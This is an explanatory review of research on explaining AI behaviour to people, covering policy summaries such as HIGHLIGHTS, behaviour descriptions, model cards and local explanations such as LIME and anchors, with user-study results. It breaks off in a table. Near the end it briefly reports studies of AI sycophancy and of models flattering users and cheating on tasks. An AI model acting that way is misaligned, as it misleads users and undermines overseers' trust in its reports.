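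Amir and Amir's algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS, picks the scenes in which the agent's choice makes the most difference. It uses the agent's own estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of the total future reward it will get by taking action *a* in situation *s*. The importance of a situation is the gap between the best and worst actions:

*I*(*s*) = maxₐ *Q*(*s*, *a*) − minₐ *Q*(*s*, *a*)

If an agent has three possible actions with values of 10, 9.5 and 9, the importance is 1, and even the worst choice is almost as good as the best. If the values are 10, 2 and −5, the importance is 15, and a mistake could be disastrous. A self-driving car might face the first situation when choosing between two streets that lead to the same place, and the second when deciding whether to brake for a pedestrian.

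HIGHLIGHTS runs the agent through many simulated games and keeps the most important scenes, along with what happened just before and after. Those scenes may all look alike, so Amir and Amir also developed HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. For example, a Pac-Man summary with room for two scenes might already contain an escape from a ghost, with an importance of 15, and a dash for a power pellet, with an importance of 8. The agent then makes a nearly identical escape, with an importance of 14. HIGHLIGHTS compares the new scene with the least important one in the summary, so it drops the power pellet and shows two escapes. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares it with the most similar scene, which is the first escape. Since 14 is less than 15, it leaves out the new scene and keeps the power pellet.

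Amir and Amir acknowledge that one terrible action can make a situation look important even if the agent would never take that action. Adding a fourth action with a value of −5 to the situation with values of 10, 9.5 and 9 raises its importance from 1 to 15. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) instead used the gap between the best and second-best actions in its Pac-Man experiment. This gives 0.5 for that situation and 8 for the one with values of 10, 2 and −5. Both formulas depend on the agent's estimates, so they may miss important situations if the agent is badly trained.

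Amir and Amir tested their summaries with three Pac-Man agents that had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. In the first experiment, 40 online workers watched summaries of two agents at a time, with the scores hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned 10 cents whenever they chose the better agent. Each summary had five short scenes, which were either selected by HIGHLIGHTS, taken from the start of play or picked at random.

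Workers' odds of choosing correctly were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the opening scenes, and 2.4 times as high as with random scenes. The opening scenes were especially misleading when workers compared the best agent with the worst, probably because the best agent took more risks early in the game. The advantage of HIGHLIGHTS over random scenes was significant for only one pair of agents, those trained for 400 and 2,000 games.

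A second experiment, with 48 workers, compared the two versions of the algorithm. For the two weakest agents, which were the hardest to tell apart, the odds of choosing correctly were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with HIGHLIGHTS. Workers often mentioned a scene in which the ghosts caught the weaker agent. For the easier pairs, the two versions did not differ significantly, but both did better than random scenes.

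The workers' confidence didn't reliably reflect their accuracy. In the first experiment, they compared the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS summaries than with random scenes, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers don't realize what a short summary leaves out.

### Do dramatic scenes give a false impression?

The moments when a choice matters most are often unusual. Someone who sees a self-driving car only in near-collisions may decide that it is reckless or very good at avoiding accidents, without learning how it behaves on an ordinary trip. Amir and Amir noticed that some workers justified their choices by citing a single event, and recommend telling viewers how likely each situation is.

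They also argue that ordinary scenes can be even less informative. A video of a car on a clear highway doesn't show what it will do when another driver cuts in. Their results fit this argument, since workers did worse with random scenes, which mostly show common situations. Septon and colleagues tested the question more directly by showing some people HIGHLIGHTS scenes and others the situations that the agent met most often. People then judged the agent's priorities, such as whether it preferred eating ghosts or power pellets. HIGHLIGHTS helped with the Pac-Man agents, but Septon and colleagues don't claim the same benefit for the driving agents they also tested.

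This answers only part of the objection. A viewer can still pick the better player when both summaries exaggerate how often the agents face danger. Neither study asked people how often an agent gets into trouble or what it does in routine situations, which someone deciding how closely to supervise it would want to know. Adding a few typical scenes and labeling every scene with its frequency might help, but the added scenes would leave less room for those where mistakes have serious consequences.

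### Matching the examples to the learner

HIGHLIGHTS makes no assumption about how viewers will use the scenes. Machine teaching starts from such an assumption and picks the examples that would best teach a learner of that kind. Lage and colleagues express the goal for a summary *T* with a fixed number of examples as:

choose *T* to maximize similarity(π̂(*T*, *M*), π*)

Here π* is the agent's real policy, *M* is how the learner is assumed to reason, and π̂(*T*, *M*) is the policy such a learner would infer from the summary.

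They considered two ways of reasoning. A learner who imitates expects the agent to do whatever it did in the most similar example. A learner who infers goals works out what the agent is trying to achieve and expects it to take the best action for achieving it. On the questions the team later gave to people, simulated learners got between 67% and 100% right when the summary suited their way of reasoning, and between 11% and 33% when it didn't.

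The team then recruited 147 online workers for a simulation test. Each worker saw one summary, which stayed on the screen while they predicted what an agent would do in nine new situations. In one task, the agent chose drugs for a patient based on six test results, which workers saw as bar charts. In the other, it moved around a grid of colored tiles. Afterward, workers described how they had made their predictions.

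| | Choosing drugs | Moving around the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with a summary for imitators | 45% | 38% |
| Correct with a summary for goal-inferrers | 33% | 37% |
| Correct by random guessing | 25% | 20% |
| Workers who described imitating | 78% | 15% |
| Workers who described inferring goals | 1 person | 27% |

The matching summary helped in the drug task, where nearly everyone who described a clear method was imitating. In the grid task, the choice of summary made no difference. Workers there who described inferring goals got 66% right, compared with 27% for those who described imitating, but these groups had only 20 and 11 people. Workers also chose their own methods, so those who inferred goals may simply have been more attentive.

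These results are more relevant to prediction than those of the Pac-Man studies. Even with the best summary, workers were wrong more than half the time, partly because they noticed the wrong things. Some thought the agent was heading for the center of the screen, although the instructions said that it responded only to the colors of the tiles. The study also had no group that saw random examples and no group that saw none, so it shows that one selection can beat another but doesn't measure how much well-chosen examples help.

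According to a paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), methods that select key situations ignore what the viewer already believes. Someone who expects a car to stop at red lights learns little from watching it do so.

### Teaching people when to defer

Prior beliefs are central to *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021), which aims to teach people when to let an AI answer for them and when to answer themselves. The paper assumes that a person starts with a rough rule, such as deferring whenever a question seems hard. Each example then replaces that rule for similar cases, within some radius. If several examples apply to a new case, the person follows the majority, giving more weight to the closest ones.

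The algorithm repeatedly adds the example and radius that would most reduce the errors the person and the AI make as a team. A larger radius applies the lesson to more cases, but in the version tested on people, the best decision must be the same for every case within it. In a simulated image-recognition task with learners who followed these assumptions perfectly, four examples raised the team's accuracy from 91.0% to 96.3%.

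Real people need help to see where a lesson applies. In the teaching sessions, participants answered a question themselves, then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer. Next they saw two contrasting cases that showed the limits of the lesson, along with words typical of similar questions. Finally, they wrote a rule for when to trust the AI.

Mozannar and colleagues tested this on 150 online workers, who answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. The AI was a simulation that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. One group studied nine examples chosen by the algorithm. Another learned from 18 examples that an earlier LIME-based method had selected, without the contrasting cases. A third had no teaching, but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it, which the other two groups couldn't. Scores measure how closely the words of an answer match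 the correct one, out of 100:

| | Algorithm's examples | LIME-based examples | No teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Questions workers answered themselves | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Questions they left to the AI | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |
| Workers who learned the right lessons | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | – |

The algorithm's examples helped workers recognize which questions to answer themselves, but not which to leave to the AI. Overall, these workers did about as well as the untaught group, even though only the untaught group could see the AI's answers. That is a respectable result, but this difference makes it hard to say how much the teaching contributed.

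Half of the workers who saw the algorithm's examples did not learn the right lessons from them. Some wrote rules that were too broad, for example that the AI was good at questions about people, when it was good only at questions about musicians. Workers who learned the right lessons scored 62.8 overall, compared with 53.5 for the rest, but they may have been more careful workers who might have scored higher anyway.

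A real AI would probably be harder to learn about. The team first examined one of the best models for this task and found only a few small groups of questions it tended to get wrong. They switched to a simulated AI because its errors fell into clear topics, which let them check whether workers had learned the right lessons.

### Leaving the interpretation to viewers

If half the learners draw the wrong lesson from good examples, stating the lesson may work better. Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) tested this in *SySLLM* with a game in which an agent must find a key and unlock a door. They converted 50 games into written descriptions of what the agent saw and did, then had GPT-4 Turbo, an older language model, summarize the agent's behavior. According to one summary, an agent that could see only nearby squares moved forward until it hit an obstacle and then turned, following the wall on its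 right.

The 192 participants first watched two minutes of an agent's play, then rated the written summary and a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video. About 75% thought the written summary was better for understanding the agent. Some said they had to interpret the video, while the text described what the agent was doing and why.

Participants then saw either written summaries or videos of three agents, and had to find each agent among three short clips of play. Accuracy was better than chance with both formats and did not differ significantly between them. The test may have favored the videos, because people could match one clip to another by appearance without understanding the agent's strategy. Even so, it gives no evidence that people learned more from the summaries they preferred.

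In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), by contrast, 20 participants did better at answering questions about how several agents coordinated their tasks when they used a new type of summary instead of side-by-side flowcharts, but they had only a limited preference for it. Neither format used selected scenes, so the study isn't direct evidence about HIGHLIGHTS, but it is another reason not to choose a summary by asking people which one they like.

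Unlike recordings, written summaries can also misdescribe what an agent did. Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning checked GPT-4 Turbo's summaries against videos of the agents. They confirmed 82% of the points, counting partial matches as half. None of the three students who reviewed one summary accepted its claim that the agent often checked for walls in its path and on adjacent squares. Admoni and colleagues suggest attaching scenes to each written claim so that viewers can check it against what the agent did.

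## The case for telling users in words where a model succeeds and fails

Supporters of behavior descriptions think users don't need to understand a model's inner logic if they know where it succeeds and fails. For example, someone who knows that a spam filter "incorrectly flags marketing emails as spam 53% of the time" has a good reason to look in the spam folder for a missing newsletter, even if they don't know how the filter weighs each word. By contrast, a written summary of how an agent moves around a game doesn't tell users when to trust the agent.

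*Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, by Ángel Alexander Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong, proposes behavior descriptions, which can report common patterns in a system's output as well as its accuracy. Their example is a description that warns users that a photo-captioning system often labels mountain climbing as skiing. Users then know when to doubt a caption and what to replace it with.

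Cabrera and colleagues call such a description actionable. They also want descriptions to be simple enough to remember, and limited to failures that are common or have serious consequences, because people learn to ignore constant alerts.

Developers often can't fix a failure as soon as they learn of it, so a description can help people who have to work with the model in the meantime. Nobody can correct a neural network's handling of marketing emails the way a programmer corrects a line of code. Developers often need new training data, which can be expensive or hard to find, and repairing one failure may cause others.

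### Experiments with reviews, satellite images and birds

Cabrera and colleagues recruited 225 online workers, 25 for each combination of three tasks and three conditions. Some workers did the task alone, some also saw an AI's answers, and some saw the AI's answers with behavior descriptions. The researchers told everyone who saw the AI's answers that the AI was 90% accurate.

The AI was a simulation, which let the researchers control its mistakes. Each worker judged 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, two of five from one weak group and one of five from another:

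| Task | Group with 40% accuracy | Group with 20% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | Under 50 words | More than three exclamation marks |
| Labeling satellite images | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses |
| Identifying birds | Cactus wrens and house wrens | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |

Whenever a case came from a group on which the model did poorly, workers in the third condition saw a line such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

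In the review task, workers with descriptions were somewhere between 6 and 22 percentage points more accurate than those without any AI, but they would have done better still by accepting every answer the AI gave. In the bird task, the gain was between 0 and 16 points, and workers with descriptions outperformed both the AI and unaided people. With satellite images, neither the AI nor the descriptions made a significant difference to overall accuracy. People got about 90% of these right by themselves, so an AI that was right on 22 of 30 cases could do little to improve their accuracy.

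These gains are over having no AI, so they may be partly due to the AI's answers. It is more useful to compare workers who saw the AI with descriptions to those who saw it without them, and the overall difference between these groups wasn't significant in any task.

The researchers propose two ways descriptions could help. One is by helping people spot the AI's failures and override them. The best evidence comes from the woodpeckers, where workers who saw only the AI's answers did worse than workers with no AI, and descriptions removed this disadvantage. In the other five weak groups, descriptions made no significant difference. The researchers suspect that people in the review task knew the AI was probably wrong but didn't know what to do about it. But a review is either fake or real, so anyone who reversed the AI's answer on reviews with many exclamation marks would have been right four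 times out of five. Workers evidently didn't infer from the accuracy figure alone that they should reverse the answer.

The other way descriptions may help, which is plausible but weakly supported, is by leading people to follow the AI more often on ordinary cases. If its errors seem confined to a few known groups of cases, it may look more dependable elsewhere. In all three tasks, workers with descriptions did better on ordinary cases than workers without the AI. But so did workers who saw only the AI's answers, and the researchers report no significant difference between them and the workers with descriptions.

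The AI was advertised as 90% accurate but was right 73% of the time. Only workers with descriptions learned which cases accounted for the gap, so the descriptions may have helped partly by correcting a misleading claim.

Workers with descriptions also improved by about 0.6 percentage points per case in the review task and 0.3 in the bird task. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so it needs a follow-up. Descriptions didn't change how much workers said they trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they wanted to use it again.

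### Finding the groups automatically

The researchers created the weak groups in these experiments, but with a real model someone has to find them. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for finding such groups, called IntegrAI. It grew out of the earlier work on teaching with examples, in which half the learners wrote down the wrong lesson, but IntegrAI writes the lesson for them.

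The method starts with data on how people do a task alone and when they follow the AI. It converts each case into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar cases lie close together. It then looks for a region, defined by a central point and a distance around it, where one simple piece of advice would prevent many mistakes. The advice is either "use the AI's answer" or "ignore it". The score for a region *N* is:

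gain(*N*) = (mistakes in *N* if people follow their usual habits) − (mistakes in *N* if they follow the advice)

If people normally get 30 of a region's 100 photographs wrong, and would get 12 wrong by always using the AI, the gain is 18 fewer errors. IntegrAI adds regions one at a time and rejects any with too small a gain. It also limits the size of each region and can require that the same advice be best for most of the cases inside. In one test, a region had to contain between 1% and 20% of all cases, and the advice had to be best for at least 80% of the cases in that region.

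Next, a language model describes the region in words. In one example, the region contains nighttime photographs of highways with no cars. The language model is given captions of 15 photographs from inside the region and five from outside, and describes what sets the first group apart. Its first description mentions a highway at night but not the absence of cars, because the captions mention cars only when there are some.

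The program then searches for counterexamples. It finds the photograph outside the region that best fits the description and the photograph inside the region that fits it worst. In this case, the outside photograph shows a busy city street at night. The program adds both photographs to the material it gives the language model and asks for a new description. After two rounds, the description specifies a "clear and uncongested highway". Examples from outside the region are very important for making the description specific. When the researchers used photographs that all contained an apple, the language model described them as "fruit" without the outside examples and "apple" with them.

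The last step is onboarding, a short training course people take before they start work. Each lesson starts with a practice question and feedback, as in the earlier work. The learner then sees the description of the region, the advice, the accuracy of people and the AI there, and more examples. At the end, the course repeats every lesson the learner got wrong.

A description of where a model fails can fit the examples it was based on and still be wrong. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed 15 computer science students sets of photographs in which a model had often failed to detect an object. Two algorithms had chosen some of the sets, and the others were random samples of errors. The students described the kind of photograph they thought the model often failed on, and the researchers tested the model on other photographs that matched each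 description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on that kind of photograph was more than 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that object.

Only 51% of the descriptions passed. The rate was 73% with the better algorithm, 49% with the other and 35% with random errors. Descriptions that matched most of the photographs in a set were no more likely to be correct. Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the algorithms search for errors. If a model misses six stop signs in snow and detects sixty others, an algorithm may show only the six, and "stop signs in snow" will look like a weakness. Developers therefore need to check a description on new cases before giving it to users.

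### Traffic lights and exam questions

Mozannar and colleagues tested IntegrAI on two tasks with real AI models. In one, online workers looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs taken from cars. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, with help from GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model. Besides onboarding, the researchers tried recommendations, which displayed a region's description and advice whenever a case from that region came up.

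| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with the AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| With the AI, after onboarding | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| With the AI and recommendations | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| With the AI, onboarding and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

Onboarding raised accuracy on traffic lights to 82.6%, 5.4 points higher than using the AI without it. This was the only significant improvement. How much the descriptions contributed is less clear. Another group took a reduced course, with regions from a different algorithm and no descriptions, and scored 80.4%, which is a small difference for groups of only about 50 people.

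On the exam questions, onboarding made no difference. Recommendations alone appeared to make people do slightly worse, though the effect wasn't significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. They also added about six seconds per question. The researchers point out that GPT-3.5 gave a one-sentence explanation with each answer and sometimes expressed uncertainty, so people may already have known when to be careful. All the participants had also read some general information about the AI.

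The null result may also have arisen because people who know that the AI is likely to be wrong still have to find the right answer, which people without help did only 53% of the time. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) therefore asked people whether they would use the AI for each exam question, instead of asking them to answer the questions. This measures whether they can anticipate the AI's errors, separately from whether they can do better themselves.

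The 20 participants, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, judged 20 questions, studied Mozannar and colleagues' descriptions of the AI's strengths and weaknesses, then judged the same questions again. Eighteen of them improved, and the average gain was large relative to the differences between people. Participants without graduate training in computer science gained an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 11 for those with it.

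The gain is encouraging for supporters of behavior descriptions, but the study had no comparison group that judged the questions twice without teaching. Some of the gain could come from thinking about the questions a second time, or from guessing what the researchers wanted. The participants were also unusually well prepared. The researchers had first tried six online workers and, even after rewriting the instructions, trusted only two to have understood the task.

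Stringham and colleagues also suspected that the descriptions were poor. They took groups of questions that they already knew a model did badly on, and checked how well different methods could rediscover them. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 means a strong match, IntegrAI never averaged more than 3.25. Giving a language model all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common often scored close to 4, so better descriptions may not require a more complicated method.

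### Model cards, system cards and report cards

Developers already publish documents that could serve as global summaries. Researchers proposed the model card in 2018 as a standard description of a model's uses, performance and risks. According to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), 67% of the models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, have one, and half of these cards are shorter than about 240 words. System cards describe the whole product built around a model. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) argues that companies need both kinds of card, because some risks come from how a model fits into a larger system. For example, a chatbot with a search tool and a safety filter may behave differently from the model inside it.

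These documents often give test scores instead of describing behavior. *Report Cards* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to write a fuller account of another model's abilities. The writer model reads the other model's answers to a short quiz and drafts comments, then repeats this with new quizzes and merges the comments when they get too long. A finished report card has about ten entries on one subject. According to the physics card for one version of Meta's Llama 3, the model has a solid grasp of Newton's laws but has trouble identifying action-reaction pairs.

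To test whether the cards were specific enough, the researchers had a second language model match two cards to two sets of quiz answers. For high school physics, it was right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But simply assuming that the model with the better overall record had produced the better answers was right 70% of the time, so the cards added little for this task beyond showing which model was stronger. Eighteen volunteers also rated excerpts from the cards, giving average scores above 4 out of 5 for clarity, relevance and informativeness, but the study didn't ask them to predict what a model would do.

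*Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a format that is also meant to reach ordinary readers. It presents the same test records in two ways, with technical details for researchers and plain sentences for everyone else. Interviewees liked the format, but that doesn't show whether it would help them predict what a model will do.

A useful summary has to come from testing the model, because the model's description of itself and its instructions are both poor substitutes. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions of their own behavior with how they acted on nine evaluations, which covered things like bias, flattery and cheating on tasks. Even with the most favorable way of asking, these predictions were less accurate than simply averaging how other models had behaved. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), people who had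 only a chatbot's instructions were poor at predicting how it would behave.

Few studies have tested whether reading such a summary helps people predict what a model will do. Apart from Stringham and colleagues' experiment, the closest is *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025). Sixty people played a surveillance game in which they and an AI agent each flew an aircraft and identified targets. One group read a six-page document, based on a model card, about how the agent made decisions and what it did well and badly. Another group practiced with the agent for one round, and a third got only basic instructions.

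Afterward, everyone answered three questions about what the agent would do, such as whether it would head for one nearby target or a distant cluster. Readers averaged 1.85 correct answers, people who had practiced 1.84, and the third group 1.50. The difference wasn't significant, but a test with three questions and 20 people per group could easily miss a moderate effect. All the groups had also played four rounds with the agent by then, which gave the third group time to catch up.

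The interviews suggest that users benefit from knowing something about a model's inner logic. Across all groups, 23 people said it was useful to know how the agent chose its targets and routes, and 13 mentioned its strengths and weaknesses. Among those who read the document, seven said the former and nine the latter. Most people found the agent's formulas too complicated to use during the game, so they valued a rough account of its priorities instead.

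### Keeping descriptions up to date

A description of a model's behavior applies to one version, and developers often release new ones. Stringham and colleagues looked for types of school mathematics problems that models got wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo had five, which accounted for 38% of its errors. GPT-4o, a later model from the same company, had one, which accounted for 11%. Someone who had learned the first model's weaknesses would have expected too many errors from the second.

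Cabrera and colleagues reply that people especially need descriptions when a model is updated, because otherwise they keep expecting the old behavior. Developers can repeat their tests and tell users what has changed. Automatic methods make this less work for developers, but users still have to read the new description and unlearn the old one.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) recommends showing people where an AI has succeeded and failed, subject by subject, while they work with it, rather than relying only on a summary written beforehand. This would keep the information current, but someone has to find out which answers were right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who never learned the correct answers didn't significantly adjust to how good a model was. In one experiment, they followed the AI's advice 83% of the time from the first question.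 When users rarely learn whether an answer was right, as with much medical or legal advice, a description based on earlier testing may be their only warning.

### Recognizing the group in a new case

People also have to recall a description when it fits the question. In Stringham and colleagues' study, teaching improved people's judgments in ten subjects and made them worse in four. Their accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Where people got worse, they seem to have applied descriptions that didn't fit the question well.

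People who write descriptions may disagree about what a group has in common. Johnson and colleagues showed each set of photographs to three students. For 75% of the sets an algorithm selected, at least one student described a different group than the others did.

Software can instead show the relevant description next to each case, as it did for the fake reviews and woodpeckers. Workers then don't have to recognize the groups themselves, so those experiments didn't test whether they could. Advice shown at the right moment also doesn't always help, as the results on the exam questions showed.

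### Do warnings make people doubt everything?

Telling people about an AI's failures might make them distrust it even where it works well. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that information about the risks of using language models for health questions lowered every kind of trust the researchers measured, but did not change how confident people were in their decisions about when to rely on the AI. People may also learn to ignore general warnings over time. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) acknowledges this risk in its own study, which used the same reminder to verify information on every piece of advice.

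Supporters of behavior descriptions can answer that a good description also tells people where they can rely on the model. Trust ratings didn't fall in Cabrera and colleagues' experiments. In the traffic light study, onboarding raised the share of cases in which people chose to use the AI's answer from 16.5% to 25.5%, and their accuracy rose too.

Specific information can still make people unhelpfully cautious. The readers in Bowers and colleagues' game learned that the agent's aircraft could survive more damage than their own, and they were quickest to give the agent the dangerous work. But many avoided all danger themselves, so they could not earn the bonus for finishing early. Their scores were consistent but rarely among the highest, and on average no better than other players'.

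People may also accept a warning without acting on it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on an AI that tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. Labels that described this behavior and its effects changed how people saw the AI, but none made people less likely to be swayed by its advice. One explanation in the paper is that a label can make users wrongly believe they understand the system, and earlier studies have linked this false sense of understanding to greater reliance on AI.

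## The case for explaining one decision at a time

A description written in advance may not fit the case a user is looking at, and when it does fit, the user may not notice. Local explanations avoid both problems because each one concerns the output on the screen. A loan officer who has just seen the model refuse Karl can read the reasons for that refusal while there is still time to question it. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) add in *Summarize with Caution* that some people, such as patients and loan applicants, may need, or have a right to, an explanation of their own result.

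A model can also be too complicated to summarize as a whole but fairly simple near one case. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) describes a program that translates English into Portuguese. The right word for "this" depends on the gender of the noun it refers to, so a complete set of rules would have to cover every noun. But one short rule is enough for the sentence "This is the question we must address". If "this", "is" and "question" all appear, the translation will include "esta", the feminine form. They argue that global surrogates can mislead users because it isn't clear where the surrogate stops matching the model. The loan rule list, for instance, doesn't show that it is often wrong about people like Ines.

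Supporters also hope that an officer who reads an explanation with every application will gradually learn, over hundreds of cases, how the model behaves in general. This argument has fared worse in experiments than the other arguments for local explanations.

### How LIME and SHAP score the features

LIME needs only the ability to run the black box on new inputs. It explains an output in four steps:

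1. Make many altered copies of the case, for example by removing words from a sentence.
2. Run the black box on each copy and record the output.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. Fit a linear model, which adds up one number per feature, so that it matches the recorded outputs as closely as possible.

In the last step, mistakes on heavily weighted copies count the most. If *f* is the black box, *g* the linear model and *w*(*z*) the weight of a copy *z*, LIME looks for a simple *g* that minimizes:

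total error = sum over all copies *z* of *w*(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²

Suppose a model scores film reviews from 0 (negative) to 100 (positive), and gives "This film is not bad" a score of 90. To keep the example small, only "not" and "bad" can be removed:

| Words kept | Black box's score | Weight | Linear model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" and "bad" | 90 | 1 | 80 |
| "not" only | 30 | 1/2 | 50 |
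| "bad" only | 10 | 1/2 | 30 |
| Neither | 40 | 1/4 | 0 |

The best linear model gives 50 points for "not" and 30 for "bad", and those two numbers are the explanation. They are roughly right for this sentence, but a reader who applies them to "This film is not good" will expect "not" to raise the score. Ribeiro and colleagues give a similar example from a real model, and point out that LIME doesn't show users how far from the original case its numbers still hold.

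SHAP, the best-known tool for calculating Shapley values, divides the credit differently. It averages what each feature adds over every possible order of adding the features. In the example, adding "not" first lowers the score from 40 to 30, while adding it after "bad" raises the score from 10 to 90, so "not" gets +35, the average of −10 and +80. "Bad" gets +15, the average of −30 and +60. The two add up to 50, the gap between 40 and 90. SHAP guarantees this match, and Chromik and colleagues list two more guarantees. A feature that has no effect gets a score of zero, and a change in how much a feature contributes to the model produces a consistent change in its score.

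A single number per feature cannot show that "not" lowers the score by itself but raises it next to "bad". The same limit applies to newer uses of these methods. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) reports that the methods are now also applied to language models that write several words at a time.

### Anchors: rules that hold near one case

Ribeiro and colleagues designed anchors to show users where an explanation applies. An anchor is a rule that fits the case *x* and nearly always goes with the same output, whatever the other features are. For a rule *A* and a random case *z*:

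precision(*A*) = probability that the model gives *z* the same output as *x*, if *z* fits *A*

The team required a precision of at least 95%. If several rules meet this threshold, the algorithm selects the one that fits the most cases, which is the one with the highest coverage.

For Karl, the search could start with single conditions. Among the 1,000 past applicants, the model declined 80% of those with a missed payment, 60% of those with incomes under $60,000 and 17% of those with low debts, so the best one to start with is a missed payment. Adding low debt would reduce the precision to 65%, but adding an income under $60,000 raises it to 95.5%, because the model declined 105 of the 110 people who fit both conditions. The anchor is therefore "missed payment and income under $60,000, decline", with a coverage of 11%. An officer who later meets Ines can see that the anchor doesn't apply to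 her, because she earns $80,000, whereas Karl's feature attribution didn't show whether it applied to her.

Real models have far more candidate rules, and measuring each one's precision means running the model many times. So the algorithm estimates precision from samples, and takes more samples where it is still unclear which rule is better. It keeps the ten best rules at each step so that one bad early choice doesn't spoil the result. Generating an explanation took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

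Anchors can reveal strange behavior. For a system that answers questions about photographs, the anchor for one answer about a picture of a dog was the single word "what". The system also answered "dog" when asked "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?"

Anchors work less well for borderline cases. One model gave a man a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000 a year, and his anchor needed nine conditions, including his age, race, occupation and country, so it applies to almost nobody else. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that LIME may be more useful in such cases, although people may still apply its numbers too widely. Two anchors with different outputs can also fit the same case, though the team considers this unlikely.

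In tests on three datasets, even the average anchor applied to only 1% to 29% of new cases, depending on the data and the model. Users therefore need several anchors to see much of a model's behavior, but not necessarily many. For one model that predicted whether former prisoners would be rearrested, ten anchors chosen by submodular pick covered about half of all cases.

### Predicting new cases with anchors and LIME

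Ribeiro and colleagues ran a simulation test with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. For two models, one predicting income and one predicting rearrest, the students looked through ten outputs without explanations and predicted ten new ones. They then predicted ten more after seeing one explanation, and another ten after seeing a second. For two photographs, they predicted the system's answers to 20 questions before and after seeing explanations. The researchers told the students to predict only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know".

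Here precision is the share of a student's predictions that were correct, and coverage is the share of cases the student was willing to predict. Each cell gives the results with no explanation, one LIME explanation and one anchor, in that order:

| Model | Precision (%) | Coverage (%) | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54.8 / 68.3 / 100.0 | 79.6 / 89.2 / 43.1 | 29.8 / 28.5 / 13.0 |
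| Rearrest | 83.1 / 98.1 / 97.8 | 63.5 / 55.4 / 24.6 | 35.7 / 24.6 / 14.4 |
| First photograph | 61.5 / 57.5 / 93.0 | 39.8 / 71.5 / 31.9 | 18.7 / 8.6 / 5.4 |
| Second photograph | 68.4 / 76.3 / 98.9 | 30.8 / 54.2 / 27.3 | 13.9 / 11.1 / 3.7 |

Students with anchors were rarely wrong and decided quickly. With LIME, they predicted more often but made more mistakes, except in the rearrest task. In that task, a second LIME explanation lowered precision from 98.1% to 72.9%, perhaps because the students had trouble combining two sets of numbers. For the income model, precision after two explanations was about the same with either method.

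Students with anchors had high precision partly because they skipped some cases. Multiplying precision by coverage gives roughly the share of all cases that students predicted correctly. After one explanation, that share was about 61% with LIME and 43% with anchors for the income model, and 54% and 24% for the rearrest model. Students who had seen no explanation of the rearrest model got about 53%. Because the instructions discouraged guessing, the study can't show how well students with anchors would have done on the cases they skipped.

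Which result matters more depends on the job. An officer who can run the model whenever a prediction is uncertain should prefer anchors, because false confidence is the main danger. Someone who has to plan ahead for every applicant may do better with LIME. The most precise local format is also an if-then rule with a stated range, much like a line from a decision set, which complicates the case for local explanations. The study is good evidence for making clear which cases an explanation covers, but not for explaining cases one at a time.

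### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often believe they understand how a bicycle or a crossbow works until someone asks them to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik and colleagues tested whether local explanations produce the same illusion about a model.

Their participants played private lenders. A table displayed 16 loan requests, each with the model's estimate of the risk of default, and colored every cell by its Shapley value. Participants could load other requests or invent an applicant and see the result. The model was a set of 100 decision trees that used only seven features, so it was fairly simple for a black box. A moderator guided one group by video call, and a larger group worked alone online. At each stage, they rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7:

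| Stage | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing outputs only | – | 4.33 |
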